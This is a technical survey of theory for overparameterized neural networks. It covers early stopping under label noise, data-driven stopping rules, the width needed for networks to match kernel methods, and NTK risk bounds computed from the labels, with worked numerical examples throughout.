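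Bartlett and colleagues describe harmless overfitting in general as fitting the data with the sum of a simple component that predicts and a spiky component that absorbs the noise. In linear regression, harmless overfitting requires a few directions with large eigenvalues, which are used for prediction, and very many directions with small eigenvalues, over which the noise can spread thinly.

In high dimensions, ordinary kernels have a spike of this kind, which gives them a built-in ridge penalty. The two-layer ReLU tangent kernel is approximately 0.159 + (x·x')/2 for distinct inputs. At x = x', this formula would give 0.659, but the true value is 1, so the penalty is 0.341.

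Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, calculate how large this built-in penalty has to be. In their model, the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension. A fraction ε of the labels are random signs, the others are the sign of a linear function, and the error is the share of new inputs for which the predictor gets that sign wrong. Let h be the built-in penalty and k the coefficient of the kernel's linear part. Early stopping improves on an exact fit if and only if

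h/k < π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

The right side is the noise-to-signal ratio of the labels, where noise includes everything that a linear function of the inputs cannot predict. If h/k equals this ratio, no kernel in the class reaches a lower error than the exact fit at any training time. If h/k is larger, training to the end is still best for that kernel, but the penalty is too strong, and another kernel would do better.

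For the ReLU tangent kernel, h/k is 0.341/0.5 = 0.68. This is below the threshold of 0.94 for 10% random labels, so early stopping helps. It fails to help only if fewer than about 3.4% of the labels are random. For the ReLU random-feature kernel, h/k is 0.091/0.25 = 0.36, which is below the threshold even for very small ε, so early stopping always helps.

The benefit can be small, typically a few tenths of a percentage point for one kernel that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped. An explicit ridge penalty does slightly better than early stopping because it can raise h/k to exactly the right value.

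They also trained models on 7,000 photographs, of which 5,600 were correctly labelled cats and dogs and 1,400 were automobiles with random labels. Shallow networks and models with fixed features became worse at telling new cats from dogs as they fitted the random labels. Large, deep convolutional networks performed best after fitting all the random labels. The kernel calculation proves that such behaviour is possible, but it doesn't explain how training produces it in these networks.

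### Choosing the stopping time from the data

The optimal stopping time depends on β and γ, which are unknown in practice. The usual solution is to hold out part of the data and stop when the error on that part is lowest, which leaves fewer examples for training. Lepskii's method uses all the data. It compares predictors at many levels of regularisation and selects the least regularised one that does not differ significantly from the more regularised ones, but the rate is usually worse by a logarithmic factor.

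The discrepancy principle takes less computation. It stops training when the mean squared training error has fallen to σ², because the labels differ from f_ρ by noise with variance σ². A predictor with a smaller training error has probably started to fit noise.

However, the average of n squared noise terms is random, with standard deviation σ²√(2/n) for Gaussian noise. With σ = 0.3 and n = 10,000 this is 0.0013, about twice the excess risk of 0.0006 achievable for β = 1 and γ = ½. One therefore can't tell from the training error whether a part of f_ρ of that size is still missing. According to Nguyen and Mücke's account of earlier work, such rules cannot in general achieve a better rate than n^(−1/2).

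The smoothed discrepancy principle filters the training errors before comparing them with the noise. It multiplies the component of the errors along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix by the square root of the fraction of that component that training for time s would fit. This removes most of the noise, which is spread over all n directions, but keeps the directions that matter for prediction. The filtered noise has an expected mean square of σ²N̂(s)/n, where N̂(s) is the sum of the fractions and estimates the effective dimension. Training stops when the mean square of the filtered errors falls to that level. In the example above, with an effective dimension of 6, the standard deviation of the filtered noise is at most 0.00003, 40 times smaller than before filtering.

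If s is too small, the filter can hide parts of f_ρ that training has not yet fitted, and if s is too large, the filter lets too much noise through. An earlier rule by Celisse and Wahl used a single value of s and often stopped too soon. In September 2026, Nguyen and Mücke proposed a rule that stops at the first time t for which the filtered errors are small enough at all of s = t, et, e²t and so on up to n.

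The resulting predictor provably achieves the optimal rate for every β of at least ½ and every γ, without requiring either value as input. The theorem covers random features and, with an additional lower bound on the effective dimension, two-layer networks with smooth activations. It assumes that σ² is known, although one can estimate it from the data, and the threshold contains an unspecified constant.

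On synthetic data and on a dataset of concrete strengths with eight inputs, the new rule stopped later than Celisse and Wahl's and varied less between repetitions. These experiments used kernel models rather than trained networks, and did not compare the rule with stopping based on held-out error, which needs neither σ² nor the kernel's eigenvalues.

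## Adding up the terms and reading off the required width

Three of the four gaps shrink as the network widens, while the statistical gap depends only on the data and the stopping time. A complete theorem adds the four bounds, sets the stopping time to minimize the statistical gap, and requires enough neurons to make the other three gaps no larger.

### The theorem for gradient descent

Zhou and colleagues assemble such a theorem for deep networks with smooth activations. It makes the following assumptions:

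- The loss is the squared error, the inputs have length 1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1.
- The activation function and its first two derivatives are bounded.
- Training changes only the hidden weights, and the neurons of the last hidden layer start in cancelling pairs.
- The step size is at most C^(−L), and ηT lies between 1 and n/(C^L log(n/δ)).
- The width m is at least of order C^L d (ηT)⁴ log²(m/δ).

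L is the number of hidden layers, and C stands for constants that depend on the activation and may differ from one formula to the next. With probability at least 1 − δ − L² exp(−C log² m), the mean squared difference between the trained network and g_T, the result of kernel descent with the limiting kernel, is then at most of order

C^L d (ηT)⁴ log²(m)/m.

The trajectory gap and the kernel gap both contribute the fourth power of ηT, and the factor d comes from the kernel gap.

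Adding the kernel method's own bound gives the network's excess risk. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the depth factor, and taking 2β + γ > 1, it is at most

(ηT)^(−2β) + (ηT)^γ/n + d(ηT)⁴/m.

The first two terms are equal at ηT = n^(1/(2β+γ)), where each is n^(−2β/(2β+γ)). The third is no larger than that if

m ≥ d (ηT)⁴ n^(2β/(2β+γ)) = d n^((2β+4)/(2β+γ)).

With this many neurons in each layer, the network attains the same optimal rate as the kernel method. For β = ½ and γ = 1, the required width is d n^2.5, which is 10^10 d for n = 10,000 examples.

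Problems that are easier for the kernel method can require wider networks. With β = 1, lowering γ from 1 to 0 improves the rate from n^(−2/3) to n^(−1) but raises the required width from d n² to d n³. The width increases because the best stopping time is later, which gives the network longer to drift from the kernel method, and because the error it has to match is smaller.

A narrower network still has a guarantee if training stops sooner. The following values minimise the sum of the three terms for β = ½, γ = 1 and n = 10,000, with d and all constants set to 1:

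| Width | Best training time ηT | Bound on the excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 4.8 | 0.26 |
| 10^6 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 10^8 | 30 | 0.044 |
| 10^10 | 67 | 0.024 |

The kernel method's bound is 0.02. For a network with a million neurons, stopping at the kernel method's best time of 100 would give a useless bound of 100, while stopping at 12 gives 0.11. Guaranteeing the optimal rate therefore requires a width of d n^2.5. Below that width, the bound shrinks only like m^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many neurons.

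### The theorem for stochastic gradient descent

For stochastic gradient descent, Zhou and colleagues bound the expected squared difference from g_T by a term of order

C^L d (ηT)⁵ log²(m)/m + η log T.

The second term is the gradient noise, which extra width does not reduce. Setting η to n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) brings this term down to the optimal rate, apart from logarithms. Keeping ηT at its best value then takes n^((2β+1)/(2β+γ)) steps, and the first term requires

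m ≥ d n^((2β+5)/(2β+γ)).

For β = ½ and γ = 1, the required width is d n³. With 10,000 examples, this is 10^12 times d, which is 100 times the width required for full gradient descent.

Stochastic gradient descent computes fewer gradients than full gradient descent, but it takes more multiplications in total because its guarantee requires a wider network. In a network of width m with at least two hidden layers, computing the gradient on one example takes a number of multiplications proportional to m², because the weights between two hidden layers form an m × m matrix. Full gradient descent computes about a million such gradients at a width of 10^10, which takes on the order of 10^26 multiplications. Stochastic gradient descent computes about 10,000 at a width of 10^12, which takes on the order of 10^28. These totals use the guaranteed widths, and the smaller width may be enough for both methods.

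The expectation in this theorem averages over the random order of the examples, with the sample and the initial weights held fixed, so a single run can have an excess risk above the bound. By Markov's inequality, at least 90% of runs have an excess risk of at most ten times the bound.

### The required widths side by side

The table uses β = ½, γ = 1 and n = 10,000, for which the optimal rate n^(−1/2) is 0.01. The widths leave out constants and the factors in the last two columns.

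| Result | Network and training | Width | At n = 10,000 | Dimension and depth | Logarithms and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitanda and Suzuki | Two-layer, smooth, one pass of SGD | exp(n) | 10^4343 | | |
| Nguyen and Mücke | Two-layer, smooth, GD | n^0.5 | 100 | d⁵ | up to log⁶ n |
| Zhou and colleagues | Deep, smooth, GD | n^2.5 | 10^10 | d C^L | log³ n |
| Zhou and colleagues | Deep, smooth, SGD | n³ | 10^12 | d C^L | log² n |
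| Zhou and colleagues | Deep, ReLU, GD | n^7.5 | 10^30 | L^14 | |
| E and colleagues | Two-layer, ReLU, gradient flow | at least n⁶ | 10^24 | | log(n²/δ)/δ |

Nguyen and Mücke give the exponential figure for Nitanda and Suzuki in their comparison, as do Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues also report that Cao, Guo and Lei Shi later reduced this figure to a polynomial for γ = 1.

A polynomial size requirement is not always smaller than an exponential one at realistic sample sizes. Zhou and colleagues also list a theorem by Michael Kohler for combinations of many small deep networks, which requires size n^(cL(2p+d)⁴) for target functions with smoothness p. For d = 10 and p = 5, the exponent is 160,000cL. Unless the constant c is very small, the required size exceeds exp(n) at n = 10,000.

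Nguyen and Mücke's width of √n is by far the smallest in the table if we leave out the dimension factor d⁵. Including it raises the width from 100 to 10 million in 10 dimensions and to 10^12 in 100 dimensions. The theorem for deep smooth networks requires a width of d n^2.5, which is also 10^12 in 100 dimensions but is smaller than Nguyen and Mücke's in higher dimensions. They note that using more examples can reduce the factor d⁵.

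For deep ReLU networks, the exponent is 7.5 because the gaps shrink slowly as width grows. The largest term in Zhou and colleagues' theorem is of order L^(14/3) (ηT)⁴/m^(1/3). Reducing it to n^(−1/2) requires m to be at least L^14 (ηT)^12 n^1.5, which equals L^14 n^7.5 when ηT = √n. A second condition, that m be at least L^22 d³ n^3.5 up to logarithmic factors, keeps the weights near their starting values. This condition is the stricter of the two for a network with six hidden layers and 3,072 inputs, the number in a small colour photograph.

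The theorem also drops a factor of d. Zhou and colleagues bound the error of the random kernel by √(dL)/m^(1/6), but omit the d when they square this bound. Restoring it adds a factor of d³ to the width that the kernel gap requires. On the other hand, the printed width combines the trajectory gap's depth factor with the kernel gap's training-time factor, which are the worst of each kind. If the gaps are treated separately, the trajectory gap requires a width of L^14 n⁵ and the kernel gap requires L³ d³ n^7.5.

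The condition in E and colleagues' row provides a different guarantee, that a two-layer network fits arbitrary labels and stays close to the random-feature model however long it trains. It requires m to be at least of order λ⁻⁴ n²/δ, up to a logarithmic factor, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue across two kernel matrices. Since λ is at most 1/n, the required width is at least of order n⁶/δ.

The eigenvalue is usually smaller than 1/n. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere in three dimensions, the lower bound that E and colleagues cite for the random-feature part is of order n^(−5/2). Inserting it gives a width of n^12, or 10^48. They need far fewer neurons when the target is a suitable member of the random-feature RKHS and the output weights start at a size of order 1/m. For m ≥ n, they then bound the training error after time t by a constant times

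1/m + 1/(mt) + 1/√n.

The fully connected networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on photographs had 512 neurons per hidden layer, so a width of 10^10 is about 20 million times larger. Two adjacent layers of that width would have 10^20 weights between them, which would fill 400 million one-terabyte disks at four bytes per weight. With 10,000 examples, the theorems for deep networks therefore guarantee the optimal rate only for networks too large to build.

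### Why a much smaller width may be enough

Each theorem gives a width that is sufficient for its proof, but none shows that a narrower network predicts worse. A network with 1,000 neurons may therefore predict as well as the kernel method, even though these theorems don't guarantee it.

Much of the difference between √n and n^2.5 comes from how far the proofs allow the weights to move. Zhou and colleagues allow a distance of 2√(ηT), which covers any labels. Nguyen and Mücke use the fact that the labels come from a function in the RKHS plus noise. Fitting the function itself takes a limited movement, whatever the training time. Fitting noise adds a distance of order

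√(ηT · N(1/(ηT))/n),

where N is the effective dimension. At the best stopping time and for β ≥ ½, this stays bounded as n grows. Their full bound on the distance, for a constant step size, is 160 log T.

The linearisation error is then of order (log T)³/√m instead of (ηT)^(3/2)/√m. For this to be no larger than the kernel method's error, T^(−β), the width m must be at least of order T^(2β) log⁶ T. When β = ½ and γ = 1, T is √n, so the required width is also √n up to logarithmic factors.

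A similar bound for deep networks would reduce the width they require. If the weights move at most a distance R, with R at least 1, Zhou and colleagues' argument gives a squared trajectory gap of order ηT · R⁶/m. Substituting R² = 4ηT gives their (ηT)⁴/m, while a logarithmic R would give about ηT/m. If we also used the mean squared bound of order d(ηT)²/m for the kernel gap, the required width would fall from 10^10 to about 10^6 · d. This is only an estimate of what a better proof might achieve, because Zhou and colleagues do not prove a logarithmic bound on the movement in deep networks.

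### What the constants do to the numbers

The constants in Nguyen and Mücke's theorem make the required width far larger than the rate alone suggests. At n = 10,000, β = ½ and γ = 1, the bound of 160 log T on the movement is 737, and the linearisation error is at most a constant times 737³/√m. Even if that constant is 1, the bound requires 1.6 × 10^19 neurons to bring the error down to T^(−1/2) = 0.1, whose square is comparable with the excess risk of 0.01. The rate gives a width of order √n = 100, before logarithms and the dimension are included.

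The theorems also set a minimum number of examples. For smooth networks, Zhou and colleagues' result on the optimal rate requires

n ≥ (12/δ) · (18(2β + γ)/(2β + γ − 1))^((4β+2γ)/(2β+γ−1)).

With β = ½, γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires at least 120 · 36⁴, or about 200 million, examples, so it does not apply at n = 10,000 for any width. At that minimum sample size, n^2.5 is about 6 × 10^20.

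Such conditions can be much stricter than their proofs require. The corresponding formula for deep ReLU networks requires 69 billion examples, but it follows from a more general theorem that requires only ηT ≤ n/(36 log(8n/δ)), which allows a training time ηT of 20 with 10,000 examples. Taking 100 steps of size 1/5, the largest the theorem permits, gives exactly this training time. For smooth networks, the corresponding condition contains the unspecified constant C^L, so readers can't evaluate it without going back through the proof.

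For these reasons, the theorems show only that the error falls at a certain rate once the network's width and the sample size are large enough. They do not give a guaranteed error for a specific width and sample size.

### Narrow networks in an experiment

The small experiment by Zhou and colleagues used networks far narrower than their theorem requires. They drew inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in five dimensions and used the target

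y = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂x₃ + 0.04x₄² − 0.04.

They trained networks with 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons per hidden layer by gradient descent. On the same data, they ran kernel descent with the limiting kernel, which they computed numerically. Both methods used a step size of 0.2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K/n, where K is the training kernel matrix. Over five runs at each width, they measured the squared difference between the two predictors, the squared distance of the weights from their starting values, and the test error.

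The wider networks stayed closer to the kernel predictor, had a test error closer to that of the kernel method, and moved their weights less. Zhou and colleagues report these trends without estimating a rate, so the experiment supports convergence with width but does not test whether the squared difference falls like 1/m.

The theorem barely applies to networks this small. With d = 5, m = 512 and all constants set to 1, the condition m ≥ d(ηT)⁴ fails once the training time ηT passes 3.2. If the kernel's values are at most 1, training at the experiment's step size reaches that point within 16 steps.

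However, the target was easy. On this sphere, x₁ has variance 1/5, so the linear term contributes 0.05 to the variance of y, while the two quadratic terms together contribute about 0.0026. A straight-line fit would therefore explain 95% of the variance. The target formula also includes no noise. A harder test would use noisy labels and a function that the kernel learns slowly, because training would then have to run longer and the weights would have to move further.

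### An extension to two linked regressions

*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of comparison to problems in which one regression depends on the solution of another. The inner regression fits a function to labels that depend on an adjustable parameter, and the outer problem tunes that parameter so that the function predicts a second set of labels. Such problems arise in instrumental-variable regression, a method for estimating causal effects.

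The gradient for the outer problem depends on two regression functions, and El Khoury and colleagues estimate each with a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow with early stopping. Both estimates reach the optimal kernel rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the widths are at least certain polynomials in the sample sizes. The slower of the two rates limits the accuracy of the whole method.

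The analysis also converts high-probability guarantees into bounds on the average error. A network outside the guarantee could have an arbitrarily large error and dominate the average, so the analysis replaces the network's output with zero whenever the initial weights or training inputs violate certain conditions, such as a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. The average bound therefore applies to this modified predictor, not to the trained network.

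### A checklist for reading such a theorem

1. Check the loss and the kind of labels. The results in the table are for squared loss. Theorems for classification usually bound the share of wrong labels instead, and many assume that a margin separates the classes.
2. Check that the activation satisfies every stated condition. The function log(1 + e^t), a smooth version of ReLU, has bounded derivatives and satisfies Nguyen and Mücke's assumption. It is itself unbounded, so Zhou and colleagues' theorem for smooth deep networks excludes it.
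3. Find out which layers training changes and which of them contribute to the kernel at the start. With pairing only in the last hidden layer, a theorem can be about a deep network whose earlier layers have no tangent features.
4. Compare the initialisation with the one in use, including the factor in front of each layer and the size of the output weights. If the untrained network does not output zero, look for an additional error term.
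5. See whether the stopping time depends on unknown quantities. The optimal time depends on β and γ, and a guarantee at that time does not extend to a network trained until it fits every label.
6. Look for the smallest permitted sample size and the dependence on the failure probability δ, as well as for constants in the final bound. In E and colleagues' condition, going from 90% to 99% confidence requires about ten times as many neurons.
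7. Look for depth in both the width and the risk. For ten hidden layers, L^14 is 10^14, and C^L is larger only if C exceeds 25, so an exponential factor is not automatically the worse one. But in the theorem for smooth networks, a factor exponential in L also multiplies the excess risk, where adding neurons cannot remove it.

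## Bounding the risk from the labels and the initial kernel

The four-gap proof depends on two exponents, β and γ, which are unknown for a real dataset. Another proof replaces them with a number computable from the training data. This proof bounds how far the weights move before the network fits its labels, and then how well the linearised networks within that distance could fit random noise. If none of them fits noise well, none can have a much higher error on new data than on the training data.

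### The bound for two-layer ReLU networks

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, train only the hidden weights of a network with the factor 1/√m in front and output weights of ±1. Instead of pairing neurons, they start the hidden weights at a very small size, so that the untrained output is close to zero. The kernel is then the hidden-weight part of the tangent kernel. Its matrix H (no longer a Lipschitz constant) has the entries

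H_ij = x_i·x_j (π − θ_ij)/(2π),

where θ_ij is the angle between the two inputs. The diagonal entries are ½.

Let y be the vector of training labels and λ_0 the smallest eigenvalue of H. If the network is wide enough and trains until it fits the labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss on new data is at most

√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y/n) + O(√(log(n/(λ_0δ))/n)).

The loss can be any function between 0 and 1 that is zero for a perfect prediction and never changes faster than the prediction does. Half the squared error, capped at ½, qualifies. For labels of ±1, the bound also applies to the fraction of new inputs for which the network predicts the wrong sign. The bound is on the whole risk, including label noise, not only the excess risk.

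As before, yᵀH⁻¹y is the squared distance that the linearised network's weights travel to fit the labels. To derive it, let Z be the matrix whose columns are the tangent features of the training inputs, so that ZᵀZ is close to H in a wide network. In the linearised network, step k moves the weights by ηZ(I − ηH)^k y. (Arora and colleagues sum the squared errors instead of averaging them, so no 1/n appears.) The steps form a geometric series with sum ZH⁻¹y, whose squared length is

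yᵀH⁻¹ZᵀZH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y.

The real network's weights travel at most this far, apart from terms that vanish for small initial weights and large width.

The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions measures how well its functions can match random signs assigned to the training inputs. It is the highest correlation between the signs and the values of any function in the class, averaged over all choices of signs. If the complexity is small, the training loss and the loss on new data are close for every function in the class at once.

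For linearised networks within a distance D of the start, the best correlation with a sign vector ε is (D/n)‖Zε‖. The mean square of ‖Zε‖ is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is n/2. The complexity is therefore at most

(D/n)√(n/2) = D/√(2n).

ReLU neurons that switch on or off during training add terms to the complexity that shrink to zero as the width grows. A standard theorem then bounds the gap between the expected and training losses by twice the complexity, plus a term that accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Doubling the complexity's main term, D/√(2n), gives √(2D²/n), and substituting D² = yᵀH⁻¹y gives the bound.

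That theorem requires the function class to be chosen before seeing the data, but D depends on the labels. Arora and colleagues therefore apply it simultaneously to the classes with distances 1, 2, 3 and so on, and use the smallest class that contains the trained network. This adds only a logarithmic term to the bound.

### Two cases with labels of ±1

If the labels lie along a single eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, then yᵀH⁻¹y = n/λ, and the main term of the bound is √(2/λ).

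Suppose first that the training inputs are orthogonal. All off-diagonal entries of H are then zero, so H = I/2, and the main term is 2 for every choice of labels. The bound is therefore useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The kernel method learns little in this case, since it predicts zero at any new input orthogonal to the training inputs.

Suppose n = 10,000 and the labels lie along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.1n = 1,000. The main term is then √0.002, or about 0.045. The other terms still matter at this sample size. The printed proof adds 5/√n = 0.05, and the allowance for an unlucky sample is about 0.07 if λ_0 = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. The bound on the error rate is therefore about 17%, before counting any terms that depend on width.

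No eigenvalue can exceed n/2, the sum of them all, so for labels of ±1 the main term is never below 2/√n. Labels generally have components along many eigenvectors v_i, and then

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σ_i (v_i·y)²/λ_i.

The bound is small only if the labels have little weight on eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Arora and colleagues show that this holds for some simple functions, for any number of examples. For example, yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 4‖b‖² for a linear target y = b·x. With ‖b‖ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the main term is at most 0.028 in any dimension.

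### True labels and random labels

Arora and colleagues prove that a wide enough network, like kernel descent, fits the directions with large eigenvalues first. With step size η = 0.001, the error along an eigenvector halves in 7 steps if its eigenvalue is 100, and in about 1,400 steps if its eigenvalue is ½.

They tested this on two classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two classes of CIFAR photographs, with 10,000 training images each. The true labels had most of their weight on eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. Networks with 10,000 neurons fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, and took longest to fit labels constructed to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. This explains why networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments fitted random labels more slowly than true ones.

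Arora and colleagues also replaced varying shares of the labels with random ones. As the share rose, √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) increased, closely following the trend of the test error. However, they randomised the test labels as well, so some of the rise in test error would have occurred even with a perfect classifier. The experiment shows that the measure detects noisy labels, but is weaker evidence that it predicts how much a network has learned.

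These networks were also far narrower than the theory requires. The convergence theorem behind the bound assumes a width of order n⁶/(λ_0⁴ν²δ³), where ν is the standard deviation of the initial weights. Setting ν to the experiment's value of 0.01, λ_0 to its largest possible value of ½, and δ and all constants to 1 gives a width of 1.6 × 10^29 neurons.

### Deep networks and stochastic gradient descent

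Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, extend the approach to ReLU networks in which all L layers of weights are trained. The loss is logistic, and stochastic gradient descent uses each of n examples once. The theorem bounds the average classification error of the networks that training passes through, where a network's classification error is the share of new inputs for which its output has the wrong sign.

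The bound compares these networks with what Cao and Gu call the neural tangent random-feature class. It contains every linearised network whose weights in each layer lie within R/√m of their starting values. With high probability over the initial weights and the examples, the classification error is at most

4 × (the lowest average logistic loss on the training examples in the class) + O(LR/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n)).

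Increasing R lowers the first term by allowing better competitors, but it raises the second term. The required width is of order n⁷ times a polynomial in R and L, which is at least 10^28 for 10,000 examples.

The proof does not use Rademacher complexity. Near the starting weights the network is almost linear, so its loss is almost convex. For convex losses, the average loss during gradient descent exceeds that of any fixed competitor at distance r by at most

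r²/(2ηn) + ηg²/2,

where g is the largest gradient length. Here r² is at most LR²/m and g² is of order Lm, so the best step size gives an excess of order rg/√n = LR/√n. Each example is new to the network when training reaches it, so the average loss during training also estimates the loss on fresh data. Finally, the factor 4 converts logistic loss into classification error. (It is larger than necessary, since 1/log 2 = 1.44 would do.)

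If R is large enough for the class to fit the training labels, the bound takes a form similar to Arora and colleagues':

L √(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ/n), up to constants and logarithms.

Θ is the matrix of the tangent kernel for all layers. The vector ỹ can contain any targets with the correct signs and magnitudes of at least 1, because classification depends only on the sign. For two layers, Θ equals H plus twice the output-weight part of the kernel, so yᵀΘ⁻¹y is never larger than yᵀH⁻¹y. With orthogonal inputs, this addition raises the eigenvalue for constant labels from ½ to about 0.32n, which makes them easy to learn. For labels with equal numbers of +1 and −1, the eigenvalue rises only to 1.18.

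Cao and Gu computed √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n) for a five-layer network that separates the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST. The value increased with the share of flipped labels and could exceed 1 when half were flipped. The full bound is more than 20 times larger, because it also includes the factor L = 5 and a logarithmic factor of at least 4.6 for 10,000 examples. Cao and Gu describe the values for mostly correct labels as small and meaningful, but the calculation is useful for ranking labellings rather than for guaranteeing an error rate.

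### Close inputs, noise and high dimension

The smallest eigenvalue, λ_0, again shrinks as the sample grows, because two inputs at a small angle θ keep λ_0 below about θ/(2π). With 10,000 random points on the sphere in three dimensions, the closest pair is typically about 0.0003 radians apart, so λ_0 is at most about 0.00005. The required width grows at least like 1/λ_0⁴, and the training time like 1/λ_0.

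The main term need not be large if the labels are noiseless. If they come from a function in the kernel's RKHS, yᵀH⁻¹y is at most the squared norm of that function, because it is the smallest squared norm of any function in the RKHS that fits the labels. But if one wrong label gives the closest pair the labels +1 and −1, that pair alone makes yᵀH⁻¹y at least 44,000 and the main term about 3 or more. That label would barely affect the predictions elsewhere, so the bound greatly overstates its effect on the risk.

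Widespread noise makes the bound useless even if no two inputs are close. Suppose random signs replace a share p of the labels. Averaged over these signs, yᵀH⁻¹y is at least p(2 − p) times the sum of the 1/λ_i. The λ_i add up to n/2, so the sum of their inverses is at least 2n. The root-mean-square value of the main term is therefore at least 2√(p(2 − p)), whatever the inputs:

| Share of random labels | Error rate of a perfect classifier on equally noisy labels | Main term, at least |
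|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.28 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.87 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 |

When more than about 3% of the labels are random, the bound exceeds the error rate of a coin toss. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* states the result only for noiseless labels.

E and colleagues object that the bound does not rule out a curse of dimensionality, meaning that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with d. They consider Barron space, which combines the RKHSs of the random-feature kernels for all possible distributions of the hidden weights. For functions of norm at most Q in this space, they prove that the worst-case error of the random-feature model is at least a constant times

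Q/(d(n + 1)^(1/d)),

however long it trains. Halving this lower bound in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many examples. A suitably regularised two-layer network has an error of order Q/√n on the same functions, apart from logarithms.

This is because, once the inputs and random features are fixed, the model can only combine n fixed functions and its starting function. Combinations of so few fixed functions cannot approximate every function in Barron space well. The same argument applies to any fixed kernel, including Arora and colleagues'. It does not contradict their theorem, because yᵀH⁻¹y can be very large for the functions that are approximated poorly.

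Dimension affects the bound even for the polynomials that Arora and colleagues show to be learnable. For y = (b·x)^p, with p even, they bound √(yᵀH⁻¹y) by 3p‖b‖^p. When x lies on the unit sphere, b·x typically has size 1 only if ‖b‖ is about √d. For p = 2, d = 100 and n = 10,000, the resulting bound on the main term is 8.5, and reducing that bound to 0.1 takes 72 million examples.

### Later repairs

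One remedy for noisy labels is to stop the network from fitting them exactly. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data with Generalization Guarantee* (2019) does this with regularisation closely related to kernel ridge regression, and gives a data-dependent guarantee for networks of any depth. In kernel ridge regression with a penalty c added to each eigenvalue of H, a label component along v_i contributes its square times λ_i/(λ_i + c)² to the squared distance, instead of its square times 1/λ_i. With c = 1, the contribution of the close pair falls from 44,000 to about 0.0001. The training loss is then no longer zero, so the bound has to include it. In the paper's experiments, this regularisation performed about as well as early stopping.

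Zhou and colleagues cite a later result for two-layer ReLU networks that allows additive noise but still requires a positive λ_0. For Lipschitz targets, whose slope is bounded, the excess risk is of order n^(−2/(2+d)). Ignoring constants, this is 0.22 for 10,000 examples in ten dimensions, so the dependence on dimension remains severe.

*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) instead assumes that the labels suit the kernel, with (v_i·y)² proportional to λ_i². The sum yᵀH⁻¹y is then a constant times the trace of H. The paper states the resulting bound as O(tr[H]/n), but this leaves out the square root in Arora and colleagues' theorem, and tr[H]/n is always ½. All the useful information is in the constant. For labels of ±1 the constant is n/Σ_i λ_i², and restoring the square root gives a main term of

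√(n/Σ_i λ_i²).

For orthogonal inputs, the bound is again 2. If the largest eigenvalue is 0.1n and n = 10,000, the bound is at most 0.1. Random labels violate the assumption unless the eigenvalues are nearly equal, so this result does not help with noise.

*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) replaces the fixed kernel in the risk bound with one that depends on the data and on the path the weights take during training. This bound can apply to networks whose features change, but computing it requires training the network first, whereas Arora and colleagues' bound can be computed from the training data alone.

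### When to use this bound instead of a rate

The label-dependent bound is most useful for a particular dataset with nearly noiseless labels. Computing it requires solving one n × n linear system, but no estimate of β, γ or the best stopping time. One can also use it to compare two labellings of the same inputs, or two kernels on the same labels, before any training. Even when the bound is too large to guarantee anything, a much larger value for one labelling suggests that this labelling will be harder to learn with the kernel.

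A rate is better for noisy regression because it bounds the excess risk and allows for early stopping. It also shows how the error falls as the sample grows, which a single value of yᵀH⁻¹y cannot. For smooth targets, the rate can also be much faster. With β = 1 and γ = ½, the excess risk at n = 10,000 is 0.0006, while the smallest possible main term for labels of ±1 is 2/√n = 0.02. *Learning in the Right Directions* (2026) notes that local Rademacher complexity, which restricts the class of functions further, can also give faster rates under additional assumptions.

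## Problems on which trained networks beat fixed kernels, and on which they do not

All the upper bounds so far rely on the trained network staying close to a kernel predictor, so the network also has nearly the same error as the kernel. If the network is within A of a kernel predictor, and that predictor is at least B from the regression function, then by the triangle inequality the network is at least B − A from the regression function. Increasing the width shrinks A, which brings the network's error closer to the kernel's. On such a problem, a network can do much better than the kernel only by leaving the linearised regime.

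### Predictions built from n fixed functions

The lower bound of E and colleagues for Barron space, their Theorem 3.4, rests on the fact that a random-feature model can only combine n + 1 functions fixed before any label comes in. Even with noiseless labels, its worst-case error over targets of norm at most Q is at least

κQ/(d(n + 1)^(1/d)),

where κ is an absolute constant.

The proof uses waves of the form cos(ω·x) as targets, because no (n + 1)-dimensional space can approximate all of them well. Suppose 2(n + 1) of these waves are orthogonal and each has squared length 1. An (n + 1)-dimensional space can capture a total squared length of at most n + 1 from them, so at least one wave has half or more of its squared length outside the space. There are many such waves in high dimensions, so frequencies up to about k = d n^(1/d) are enough. If the norm of a wave is proportional to its frequency,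 a norm of Q allows an amplitude of Q/k, which gives the bound.

With d = 20 and n = 1,000,000, the factor n^(−1/d) is 0.50, and dividing by d gives 0.025. The rate for a regularised two-layer network gives n^(−1/2) = 0.001. Halving the first figure takes about a million times as many examples, and halving the second takes four times as many. (Both are distances, so the excess risk goes with their squares.)

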